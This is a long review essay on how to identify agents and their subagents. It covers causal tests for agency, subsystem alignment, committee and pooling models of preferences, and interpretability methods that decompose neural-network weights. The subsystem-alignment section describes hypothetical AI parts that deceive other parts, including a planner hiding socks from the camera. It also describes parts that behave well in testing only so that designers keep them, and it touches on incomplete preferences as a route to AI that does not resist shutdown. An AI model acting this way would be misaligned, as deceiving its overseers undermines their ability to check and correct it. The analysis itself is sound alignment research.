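*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies agents by looking directly for goals. It defines an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water very well, but it is not an agent, because it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider.

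Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, and because of some ice it ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also switch sides if the cheese stays where it was but the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way.

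To turn this into a general test, Kenton and colleagues distinguish each variable from its mechanism, the rule for how it depends on other variables. The mouse's position is a variable, and the chance of slipping is part of its mechanism. The mouse's choice is also a variable, and its mechanism is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks which other mechanisms change in response.

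Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse is, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position was only a means. If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, the mouse also stops adjusting to the location of the cheese. The choice is therefore a decision, and getting the cheese is the mouse's goal.

Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure correctly identifies decisions, goals and the agents they belong to, given five assumptions. Among other things, agents must choose the best available rule in every situation and break ties consistently, and experimenters must be able to make each variable depend on its causes however they like. The number of experiments grows quickly. Three variables and three mechanisms, each with only two settings, require 30 × 16 = 480 comparisons, because each of the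 30 ordered pairs must be checked under all 16 combinations of settings for the other four. In a discussion of the *Discovering Agents* announcement, a co-author said that the paper's main value was conceptual, because people can use the experiment to clarify their thinking even if they never run it.

An existing thermostat fails the test because it would carry on as before if someone replaced its heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. The same applies to many AI systems trained by trial and error, whose behaviour is fixed once training ends. The household robot passes the test by itself if its planner can learn how rewired wheels behave and plan accordingly. Otherwise, the agent includes the process that trained the planner.

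This makes the boundary depend partly on facts, since people can check whether the robot adapts, but someone still has to choose the variables. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer, its blueprint and the accuracy of its readings. If a model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and accuracy is its goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it leaves out accuracy instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. Each answer makes sense in its own model, but the thermometer's role depends on what else the modeller included.

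The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In a common design for learning systems, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. The test finds two agents in a detailed model, because the actor aims for a high rating and the critic aims for accurate predictions. A coarser model that omits the ratings has only one agent, which pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions.

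They reject a third model, in which only the critic is an agent. An analyst who used it would conclude that the system was not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward, although the actor and critic together are trying to do so. So there can be several correct ways to divide a system into agents, as well as incorrect ways that hide what the whole system is doing.

The procedure fails when separate agents have the same goal. If a person and a robot both act to satisfy the person's preferences, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to correct it. The result may be good enough for someone who only wants to know the team's goal, but it doesn't help determine whether a fault lies with the person or the robot.

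A commenter on the announcement raised the more basic objection that the test works only after someone has separated variables from mechanisms. It is not obvious, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a decision rule. A co-author replied that repeated trials separate the two naturally, because a mechanism stays the same within a trial and can change between trials. He added that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat reflects a decision by its designers. The reply works well for the mouse, but it is less clear how to apply it to a person or robot that changes its whole strategy in the middle of a task.

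The test also has a consequence for modularity. Many methods for learning about causes assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one leaves the others as they were. For instance, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way however many mountains a country has. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for agents, because an agent's decision rule responds to changes in the mechanisms that matter to its goals. An engineer who fits the robot with faster wheels may therefore change how its planner chooses routes without editing the planner's code.

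## When the parts of an agent have aims of their own

Kenton and colleagues' test can find agents inside an agent, such as the actor and the critic in a learning system. These parts are subagents in the ordinary sense, which is narrower than Garrabrant's formal relation. Subagents make an agent harder to change piece by piece, because when one part is replaced, the others may respond in ways that serve their own aims.

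### When to call a part an agent

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems of people and AI, uses a loose test for agency in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan. The test is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Kulveit counts a system as an agent if a description in these terms is short and efficient. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" helps a listener predict where the cat will run, while a physical description of the cat would be far longer.

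By this test, the household robot's evaluator is a poor candidate for having aims of its own. It adds points for a tidy floor and subtracts points for a broken cup, and saying that it wants tidiness does not help anyone predict what it will do. The planner is a better candidate. Someone who knows that it seeks high-scoring plans can predict that it will find a way around a new sofa, without knowing how it searches.

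*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent, roughly, as a stable pattern inside a system whose available choices affect what happens outside it. The definition does not mention goals, so the robot's speed controller might qualify just because its settings have different effects. *A Matter of Time* (2026) is stricter about groups, for which memory and coordinated planning are not enough. It requires evidence that the group as a whole renews the constraints that hold it together, has its own standard of what keeps it going, and measures and controls things in ways that its members' agency does not fully explain. Kulveit's test seems the most useful for studying conflict inside an agent, because a part can work against the rest without being able to sustain itself.

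### Parts at cross purposes

*Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) discusses how to keep an agent's parts from working against each other. It starts with a deliberately crude design in which an epistemic subsystem aims only at accurate beliefs, and an instrumental subsystem relies on those beliefs to measure its own success. An instrumental subsystem that becomes much more capable than the epistemic one may try to deceive it.

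Suppose the robot's planner gets a better score when the memory lists fewer socks on the floor. It can shorten the list by putting socks in the laundry basket or by pushing them under the carpet, where the camera cannot see them. A weak planner may never find the second method, but a strong one may find every place that the perception unit fails to check.

Demski and Garrabrant call a design robust to relative scale if it does not rely on its subsystems being similarly powerful. They distinguish this from robustness to scaling up, when the system gets better at optimising, and to scaling down, when it gets worse. Their practical example is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake data, such as images, and another tries to tell the fake data from real data. Training can fail if one network gets too strong, because no useful signal is left to learn from. Similarly,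 a new planner can outperform the old one in every bench test and still make the owner's robot worse.

A commenter asked how an epistemic subsystem could be too strong. Garrabrant answered that a subsystem with the goal of making its map match the world might distort the map slightly to trick other parts into giving it more control, then use that control to make the world more predictable. In the household, this could mean locking the children out. He considered the story "pretty unrealistic" and thought a system was much more likely to go wrong in some random direction.

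Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why an agent might end up with conflicting parts:

- **Subgoals.** An agent that builds houses may need a part that works on stairs. This part causes trouble if it pursues better stairs at the expense of the house.
- **Pointers.** The part should care about stairs only as they contribute to a house, but if it carried the whole goal, it would be a second house-builder. It therefore needs some indirect instruction, such as to satisfy an inspector, and it may then learn to convince the inspector instead of building good stairs.
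- **Search.** Designers who cannot write a part themselves can search through many candidates and keep one that performs well. The result may have a goal of its own, which only has to agree with the designers' goal in the cases they check. A search for a good pizza maker might produce a system that aims to knead dough, and it would do well until someone supplied ready-made bases.

They think conflict may be fairly easy to avoid in parts that people design entirely. It is harder to avoid in parts found by search, because nobody chose the goals those parts end up with. A sufficiently capable part might perform well during testing only so that the designers keep it.

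The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the argument seems to assume subagents with long-term goals. When he writes a post, he aims to write a good one and rarely thinks about his overall goals, but he still does not recheck every word. A subgoal can have a time limit, a restricted set of actions or a preference for familiar methods. Shah also thought the crude design's main fault was that its epistemic subsystem could not observe the agent's actions. A perception unit with a record of the robot lifting the carpet would have a reason to look underneath.

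Garrabrant partly addressed this in his answer to the other commenter. He agreed that designers would give an epistemic subsystem a more modest goal, such as making its map better than any slightly different map. But at small scales, a part with this goal behaves like one that tries to make the map match the world by any means, so a search for the first may find the second. Shah's limits therefore seem a good answer for parts that people design, or whose limits something else enforces, but a weaker one for parts found by search.

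Another commenter, who builds machine-learning models, pointed out that a narrow output can enforce such limits. One of these models only selects which items to show a user, so even a vastly more capable replacement could do little harm. David Manheim replied that if nobody can give a subsystem the full objective, even a simple one will aim at something slightly different. Both points seem right, but a narrow output limits the damage only if the rest of the agent does nothing drastic in response. For example, the robot's perception unit sends only short statements, but "the floor is clear" can still lead to a broken cup.

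### A committee in which every member has a veto

An agent's choices, as well as its design, might provide evidence of subagents. Standard theory describes an agent's preferences with a utility function, which gives each option a number so that the agent prefers options with higher numbers. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) considered agents with incomplete preferences, which sometimes refuse to trade either of two options for the other. He argued that such an agent can behave like a committee whose members must all agree to any change.

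A later example of his involves two people, David and John, who share a pizza. Three of the toppings have these utilities:

| | David | John |
|--|--|--|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David will swap mushroom for pepperoni, which both prefer. John vetoes swapping either one for anchovy, and if they already have anchovy, David vetoes swapping it for either of the others.

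No single utility function describes these choices. The pair have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, so all three would need the same utility, even though the pair prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Yet nobody can exploit them with a series of swaps that ends in a worse pizza, because they never accept a swap that either of them dislikes.

Wentworth claims more generally that a committee can reproduce any consistent preferences, meaning those without cycles. For a finite set of options, the committee can have one member for each complete ranking that agrees with the known preferences. In the pizza example, the only fixed preference is for pepperoni over mushroom. The three rankings that agree with it are David's, John's and one with anchovy in the middle. A committee of all three would make the same choices as David and John. The smallest number of members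 needed, here two, is called the order dimension. The choices therefore determine the minimum size of a committee, but not its actual size or whether one exists.

Wentworth was especially interested in systems whose preferences depend on their history. In a financial market, the distribution of wealth among traders affects later trades, even if prices end up the same. The traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between distributions. People's choices also depend on their history, and he suggested that a person behaves approximately like a committee in most situations. His argument assumes that a system with no preference between two options keeps the one it has. It also leaves out uncertainty, which he called a wide-open problem.

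Wentworth later changed his mind about the committee. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes a system that others cannot drain of resources from one that never passes up a guaranteed gain. Suppose a cook refuses to trade one mushroom for one pepper, and also refuses to trade one pepper for two mushrooms. The cook loses nothing by refusing, but would have gained a mushroom by making both trades.

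*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and a co-author, applies this idea to the pizza committee. Suppose David and John start with mushroom on half of all evenings and anchovy on the other half. Each evening, someone offers them anchovy if they have mushroom, or pepperoni if they have anchovy. They veto every offer. If John agrees to accept anchovy for mushroom, and David pepperoni for anchovy, they eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom. David's average utility rises from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2.

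The agreement needs adjusting if the offers are unbalanced. If David and John start with anchovy on four evenings out of five, the same agreement lowers David's average from 2.6 to 2.2. To avoid this, they can make a random draw when they sign that gives David a one-in-four chance of losing his veto. The expected share of anchovy then stays at 80 per cent, and pepperoni replaces mushroom for the other 20 per cent. Both gain again, as David's expected average rises from 2.6 to 2.8 and John's from 1.2 to 1.4.

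Wentworth and his co-author concluded that an agent with such gaps in its preferences has a reason to modify itself until one utility function describes it. If so, a committee is unstable, and its members will agree to act as a single agent. They also listed weak points in the argument. In it, the members think ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they trade, and they might disagree about which offers to expect.

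This argument threatened the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that do not resist shutdown. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, he objected that it considers only the veto rule. An agent with two utility functions could instead follow a rule he calls Caprice. The agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well by both functions and better by one, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If it has mushroom and foresees offers of anchovy and then pepperoni, it may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, but it will not keep the mushroom. It avoids the loss and still has incomplete preferences. An agent that does not foresee the offers will not know what it missed, so it has no reason to modify itself, although a designer who foresees them might modify it.

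Another commenter suggested that Caprice would complete the agent's preferences over time, as each choice settled another comparison. Thornley replied that this might take a very long time or never finish, but he admitted that an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no reason to preserve those gaps. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues more broadly that no theorem of the kind people cite shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing worse options than they could have had.

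Thornley seems right that preference gaps alone do not show that an agent has members with vetoes. The robot might refuse both swaps because two units each block one of them, or because a single planner uses two scores. An engineer who wants to replace a unit needs to know which explanation is correct, and the robot's past choices may not be enough to tell.

### Many sets of members for one agent

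Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give a different account of how members form a whole. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and treat a higher probability as a stronger preference. They combine members by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome, after raising each to the power of that member's weight:

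P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ ÷ Z

The weights β are not negative and add up to 1, and Z makes the final probabilities add up to 1. A member with a positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it probability 0. Linear pooling, the main alternative, takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Lee and colleagues chose the logarithmic version partly because many neural networks, including language models, add up scores in their last layer before converting them into probabilities, and this is equivalent to logarithmic pooling.

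Suppose the robot turns left or right at a junction, each with probability 0.5, and we want to describe it as two members with equal weights. Pooling then takes the square root of each product:

| Member 1 (left, right) | Member 2 (left, right) | Square roots | Pool |
|--|--|--|--|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 and 0.4 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.3 and 0.3 | (0.5, 0.5) |

Both pairs produce the same robot, so its turns cannot show whether it contains two mildly opposed members or two strongly opposed ones.

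This is a special case of their factorization theorem. Take any distribution P that gives positive probability to each of finitely many outcomes, any number of members from two upwards, and any weights of which at least two are positive. Some set of members, all different from each other and from P, then pools to exactly P. The proof works by choosing all but one of the members almost freely and solving for the last. With two equal weights and a chosen member Q, the other member must be proportional to P² ÷ Q. For example, if P is (0.5, 0.5) and Q is (0.2, 0.8), then P² ÷ Q is (1.25, 0.3125), which rescales to (0.8, 0.2).

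The investigator can even choose some members in advance. Someone who suspects that the robot contains a malicious member can write down that member's preferences, give it a positive weight and find other members so that the group as a whole still matches the robot. This works as long as the malicious member gives every outcome a probability above 0. As with Krohn and Rhodes's cascades, such a division exists for every system of a certain kind, so its existence is no evidence about how a particular system works.

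Lee and colleagues also asked when every member benefits from joining. They measure a member's welfare by the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to outcomes. A member gains if this average is higher when outcomes follow the pool than when they follow its own distribution. With only two outcomes, if one of two different members gains, the other loses. In the junction example, both lose. If both favour left but one favours it more strongly, the pool lies between them, so one gains and the other loses. Linear pooling cannot benefit all its members, however many outcomes there are.

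With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone. Suppose two equally weighted members both mostly favour staying in the living room:

| | Living room | Kitchen | Hall |
|--|--|--|--|
| Member 1 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Member 2 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Pool | 0.934 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Each member's welfare rises from −0.55 to −0.49 bits. The pool puts less weight on each member's own second choice but more on their shared favourite.

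Some sets of members cannot all benefit unless some of their weights are negligible, as when each member is almost certain of a different outcome. Splitting a member that benefits can produce a part that loses, even though the pool stays the same. Copying the whole and altering each copy very slightly usually does not make all the members gain either. But if a whole can be divided so that every member gains, so can every sufficiently similar whole.

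The paper applies the theory to a pattern that some users of language models have reported, in which training a model to be helpful makes it easier to elicit hostility. Suppose a trainer increases the weight of a benevolent member, does not reduce the weight of any member that agrees with it, and keeps the pool nearly unchanged. The weight of some opposed member must then increase to cancel the benevolent member's extra influence. A trainer who allows the model's behaviour to change more need not strengthen an opposed member.

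The theory also treats predicting an outcome as preferring it. This may suit a member that acts to make its predictions come true, but a perception unit that expects a cup to fall need not prefer that it fall. Lee and colleagues caution that the members need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model. Their theorems therefore describe how members would combine if a system had them, and an investigator needs other evidence to show that a system has members.

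### Agents at several levels

Kulveit wants a theory that can describe an agent and its subagents together. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he compares the present to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood a good deal about conflict but had no common mathematics for it. He thinks game theory works well for agents at the same level, such as two companies, but that nothing comparable exists for a company and its employees.

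He requires that the whole and its parts be the same type of mathematical object, that the theory be able to describe real situations such as conflicts between levels, and that the objects represent something like goals and beliefs. Voting theory fails the first requirement if it starts with agents and ends with a contract. Cartesian frames fail the third because they cannot express a company's wish for more loyal employees.

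Kulveit's hardest example is a cult. Its members approve of what it does, so comparing their present goals with the cult's shows no conflict, yet they seem to have lost some of their agency to it. In a family that works well, by contrast, both the family and its members can do more. He hopes a theory could define precisely what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts, and help specify how an AI system should handle conflicts among the goals people give it.

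Richard Ngo, a co-author of the pooling paper, similarly wants a theory of agency that applies at many levels. He thinks it has to include conflict among an agent's own goals, because these are often the biggest obstacles to one another. Logarithmic pooling meets Kulveit's first requirement, since a pool of distributions is another distribution and can join a larger pool. But it does not handle the cult, because once a member has adopted the cult's distribution as its own, its welfare is the same inside and outside the pool, and the measure shows no loss.

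In the comments on *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit wrote that he expects the first AI systems with general intelligence to be composite in much the way a human mind is. A commenter answered that describing a human mind as several agents is possible but not very useful, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter expected the components of the first such AI systems to differ in abilities and tendencies, but not to be much like agents. Another commenter warned that the rules for small parts and large wholes may differ, as they often do in physics.

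The sceptics have the better case when the only evidence for subagents is that a description in terms of them fits, because the committee and pooling results show that such descriptions are easy to construct. But these results do not rule out cases where attributing separate aims to the parts helps predict what happens after a change. Suppose the robot's owner installs a faster planner and lets the perception unit aim the camera, and the planner starts hiding socks under the carpet. If the perception unit learns to check there, and the planner then finds new hiding places, the owner needs to attribute an aim to each part to predict what they will do next. If only the planner adapts, it is simpler to describe the robot as one agent with a poor camera.

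## What trained neural networks show about finding parts

An investigator who can examine and alter an agent's internals can look for its parts by disabling one piece at a time and seeing what stops working. This is more direct than inferring the parts from the agent's choices. Biologists have long done this with animals. To learn how far to trust the method, someone has to try it on a machine whose parts engineers already know.

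### Disabling transistors one at a time

Jonas and Kording ran such a trial on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). Another team had photographed the chip and traced its wiring, which made an accurate simulation possible. Its known parts include registers that store numbers, a unit that does arithmetic, and a decoder that turns instructions into signals. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as if they were an animal's behaviours. They forced each of 3,510 transistors in turn to stay on, and counted a game as lost if it never drew its first frame.

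| Games lost | Transistors |
|--|--|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

A neuroscientist might conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use. Suppose one transistor helps to carry a 1 from one column of a sum to the next, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs that carry before its first frame. Disabling the transistor would then stop only Donkey Kong, but a fourth game, or a later stage of Pitfall, might need the carry too. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

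Their other methods did little better. The switching rates of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of these transistors directly helped set it. Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated all the transistors as independent failed badly, much as studying pairs fails for the staircase lamp. A statistical test of influence between regions correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

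The choice of machine explains part of the failure. The 6502 is a general-purpose processor, and the difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall lies in programs stored outside it, so no division of its transistors could have separated the games. A neural network holds what it has learned about a task within itself, so a search for task-specific parts is more likely to succeed. But an investigator who tests only a few tasks can still mistake a general-purpose part for a task-specific one, as happened with Donkey Kong.

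### Strong connections and separate jobs

Each layer of an artificial neural network consists of units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. Engineers don't usually assign jobs to the neurons, so finding out whether the network has modules requires examining it after training.

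Researchers have looked for two kinds of module. A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest, like the cubicles of one room in Simon's building. A functional module does a particular job, so an engineer can remove that function by removing the module, or use it elsewhere by moving the module. A system can have one kind without the other. If each of two chips runs half of the household robot's perception program and half of its planner, the chips may be structural modules, but neither has a job of its own.

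In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for structural modules. They split each network into 12 groups of neurons using spectral clustering, an algorithm that divides a graph into groups by its connections. They scored each split by its n-cut, which is the share of each group's total connection strength that leads outside the group, summed over all the groups. For the building with four cubicles, dividing by rooms gives an n-cut of about 0.01. Grouping A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives 2, the highest possible score for two groups.

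A low n-cut might come from the sizes of the weights rather than their arrangement. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer to make 50 random versions of each network, and clustered those too. If the arrangement made no difference, a trained network would have only a 1 in 51 chance of scoring lower than all its shuffles. Trained networks were often more clusterable than their shuffles, but not always. The earlier *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports the opposite for one group of networks that learned to read handwritten digits without dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training. Before the researchers pruned any weights, these networks were on average less clusterable than their shuffles.

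In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Róbert Csordás and colleagues looked for functional modules in trained networks. They froze a network's weights, chose one of its tasks, and trained a mask that kept or deleted each weight, with a penalty that favored deleting every weight the task did not need. The mask could not rescale weights, since that might have created a new solution instead of revealing the existing one. The surviving weights counted as the module for that task. To test whether other tasks needed the same weights, the researchers inverted the mask, deleting the module and keeping everything else. If the module served only its own task, the network would fail at that task but still perform the others.

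They found that networks tend not to reuse parts. A network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers mostly used different weights for the two sums, although the operation was the same. An engineer who repaired one adder would have to repair the other separately.

Clustering does not show what a group of neurons does, and a mask can select weights scattered across the network. Masks come closer to showing what someone needs to know before replacing a part. But they can find modules only for tasks the researchers thought to list, just as the transistor experiment could sort transistors only by the games it used.

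### Conditions that produce modules

Two experiments with simulated evolution suggest why some networks become modular. In 2005 the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W. One goal was to compute whether X differs from Y *and* Z differs from W. When this goal never changed, the circuits that evolved usually worked but were not modular. In other runs, the goal switched every 20 generations between this one and a version with *or* in place of *and*. These circuits developed a separate piece for each comparison and another piece that combined the answers. After a switch, only the combining piece had to change, and the population adapted within a few generations. Switching between goals that shared no subproblems did not have this effect.

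Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found in 2013 that modularity can evolve under a constant goal if selection also penalizes connections. They evolved neural networks that received eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether both sides showed an object. They selected some populations for accuracy alone and others for both accuracy and less wiring. The networks selected for less wiring became more modular, often with separate halves for the left and right pixels, and they also solved the problem more reliably.

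Both experiments used tiny networks and problems that the researchers knew how to divide. A language model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. Its training usually doesn't switch between related goals or penalize each connection, so there is less reason to expect its neurons to form neat groups. But it might still have parts that are not groups of neurons.

### Writing the weights as a sum

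Parameter decomposition looks for such parts by splitting the network's weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, and those neurons may also have other functions. The researchers propose that the fact still corresponds to one component, a set of contributions to the weights that someone could subtract without changing the network's output on any input for which it does not use the fact.

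The components are meant to add up to the original weights, with each as simple as possible and as few as possible needed for any one input. They do not strictly partition the weights, because several components can contribute to the same weight.

Different sets of components can add up to the same weights, so the sum alone does not determine the components. For example, a layer that passes on two numbers unchanged can be split into one component that copies the first number and another that copies the second. It can also be split into one component that writes the average of the two numbers in both places and another that writes half their difference (the first minus the second) in the first place and the negative of that in the second. The table shows what each component produces.

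| Input | Copying each number | Average and difference |
|--|--|--|
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) + (0, 0) | (2, 2) + (2, −2) |
| (4, 4) | (4, 0) + (0, 4) | (4, 4) + (0, 0) |

Both splits reproduce the layer exactly. The first is better if one of the two numbers is always zero, and the second is better if the numbers are always equal or opposite, because each input then needs only one component. Inputs such as (5, 2) and (3, 1) need both components under either split, so this criterion favours neither. The components therefore depend on the inputs as well as the weights.

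Braun and colleagues' original method needed memory for a full copy of the network for each component, and the researcher had to guess how many components would be active at once. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a successor that scales better, called adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD. It works as follows:

1. Write each layer's table of weights, W, as a sum of components plus a small remainder. Each component has a list v that determines what it reads and a list u that determines what it writes: W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder.
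2. Train a second network to predict, for each input, how important each component is, from 0 to 1.
3. Turn components down at random, but never below their predicted importance. A component with importance 1 stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1.
4. Penalise any difference between the output of this altered network and that of the original. Besides the random settings, search for the permitted settings that do the most damage, and penalise the difference there too.
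5. Penalise high importance, so that each input needs few components, and add a further penalty for components that many inputs need.
6. Adjust the components and the predictions to reduce the total penalty, and repeat.

The fourth step is stricter than deleting all the unimportant components at once. If one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one changes the output, so the fourth step counts both as important. It also rules out a decomposition that has one component for each example in the data. That decomposition could reproduce every answer if only the right component were active, but its answers would be wrong if others were partly switched on.

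### Components in toy networks and language models

Researchers first tried the approach on toy networks whose correct parts they thought they knew. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested a version with random but not adversarial settings in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). One of their networks compresses five input numbers, most of them usually zero, into two and then reconstructs them. The first table of weights should have five components, one for each input. The method was allowed up to 20 and found five of noticeable size, which pointed in the correct directions to three decimal places. When the researchers inserted a layer that passes its two numbers on unchanged, the method found two more components that added up to that layer.

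Another toy network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. For the weights leading into the neurons, both 2025 methods found 100 components, one for each function. For the weights leading out, Braun and colleagues' method again found about 100, while Bushnaq and colleagues' newer method found a single block of 50 that always work together. Bushnaq and colleagues think the older result came from a bad guess about how many components should be active, but they admit that they were unsure of the right answer at first. Their own method also breaks the block into about 100 components if the penalty on importance is too high. Those components reproduce the network's outputs poorly, which is a good reason to prefer the single block.

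Nobody has a list of the correct parts of a real language model. The 2026 method decomposed a small model with 67 million parameters and four layers. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available components were used, and the model needed an average of 205 of them to process each word or piece of a word. Many of the components had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to opening brackets.

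Some of these components are spread across the model's built-in divisions. Each layer has six attention heads, which are built-in units that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. In the second layer, a pair of components that directs attention to recent words is spread over several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution, every head that had attended substantially to recent words stopped doing so. Removing only one head would not remove this function.

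The decomposition is still rough. If the model runs only on the components that the method considers important, its average prediction error rises from 2.71 to 2.94, about the same as the original model's error 12 per cent of the way through training. The remaining components are not fully safe to remove either. The most damaging combination found in a 20-step search changed the model's predictions by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means no change, and the one found in a 320-step search changed them by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because very unusual combinations can exploit tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

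The choice of test can also change how many parts a behaviour seems to have. For a prompt that ends inside an angled bracket, 14 components are enough to predict the closing bracket if everything else is switched off. If an adversary can switch some of the others partly on, these 14 fail completely. Two of the most important components are late in the network. Removing one lowers the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046.

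Editing a component is a better test of whether it is a module. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a component that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and rewrote its output so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. A conventional adjustment trained on 947 examples did better, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case.

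In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only what a model uses for chosen inputs, leaving everything else in one large remainder. Their method also trains on ordinary text so that the components interfere as little as possible with other behaviour. In a 12-layer model, they looked for the mechanisms that complete two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". When they swapped the outputs of two pairs of components, the model completed each line with the other's abbreviation. Its predictions for most other text hardly changed, including most places where "np" or "pd" was correct for another reason. The method had not trained the components to survive such a swap, so this is good evidence that they do the job attributed to them. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge, however, that short memorised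 phrases are an easy case.

Larger models are harder to decompose. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one table of weights in each of three models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. Their method ties each component to a recurring pattern in the model's internal signals, and trains the components to reproduce the table's output instead of the model's final output. To compare their method with VPD, they gave a language model four texts that activate one component and a fifth that activates a different one, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

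| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | VPD |
|--|--|--|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

In the largest model, removing selected components also changed the intended internal patterns 6.7 times as selectively as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. This test somewhat favours Cao and colleagues because it measures the same kind of pattern that their method trains on, although they learned a separate set of patterns for the test. They also dropped the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, after finding its effects mixed or negative. An engineer who plans to delete many components at once might still want that guarantee.

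### Repeating the search

If a network had one correct set of parts, a good method should find it from any random starting point. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their language model five times from different starting points. They matched each component in one run with the most similar component in another, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.52 for what components read, 0.48 for what they write and 0.28 for whole components. Untrained components score about 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01, so the runs match much better than chance would predict, but most components in one run have no close counterpart in another.

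There are at least two explanations. The search may stop before it reaches the best decomposition, or many decompositions may be equally good, as in the layer that copies two numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the second quite possible. They point out that neural networks learn well partly because many different settings of their weights work, and they doubt that there must be a single true set of mechanisms. Their measurements do not distinguish between the two explanations.

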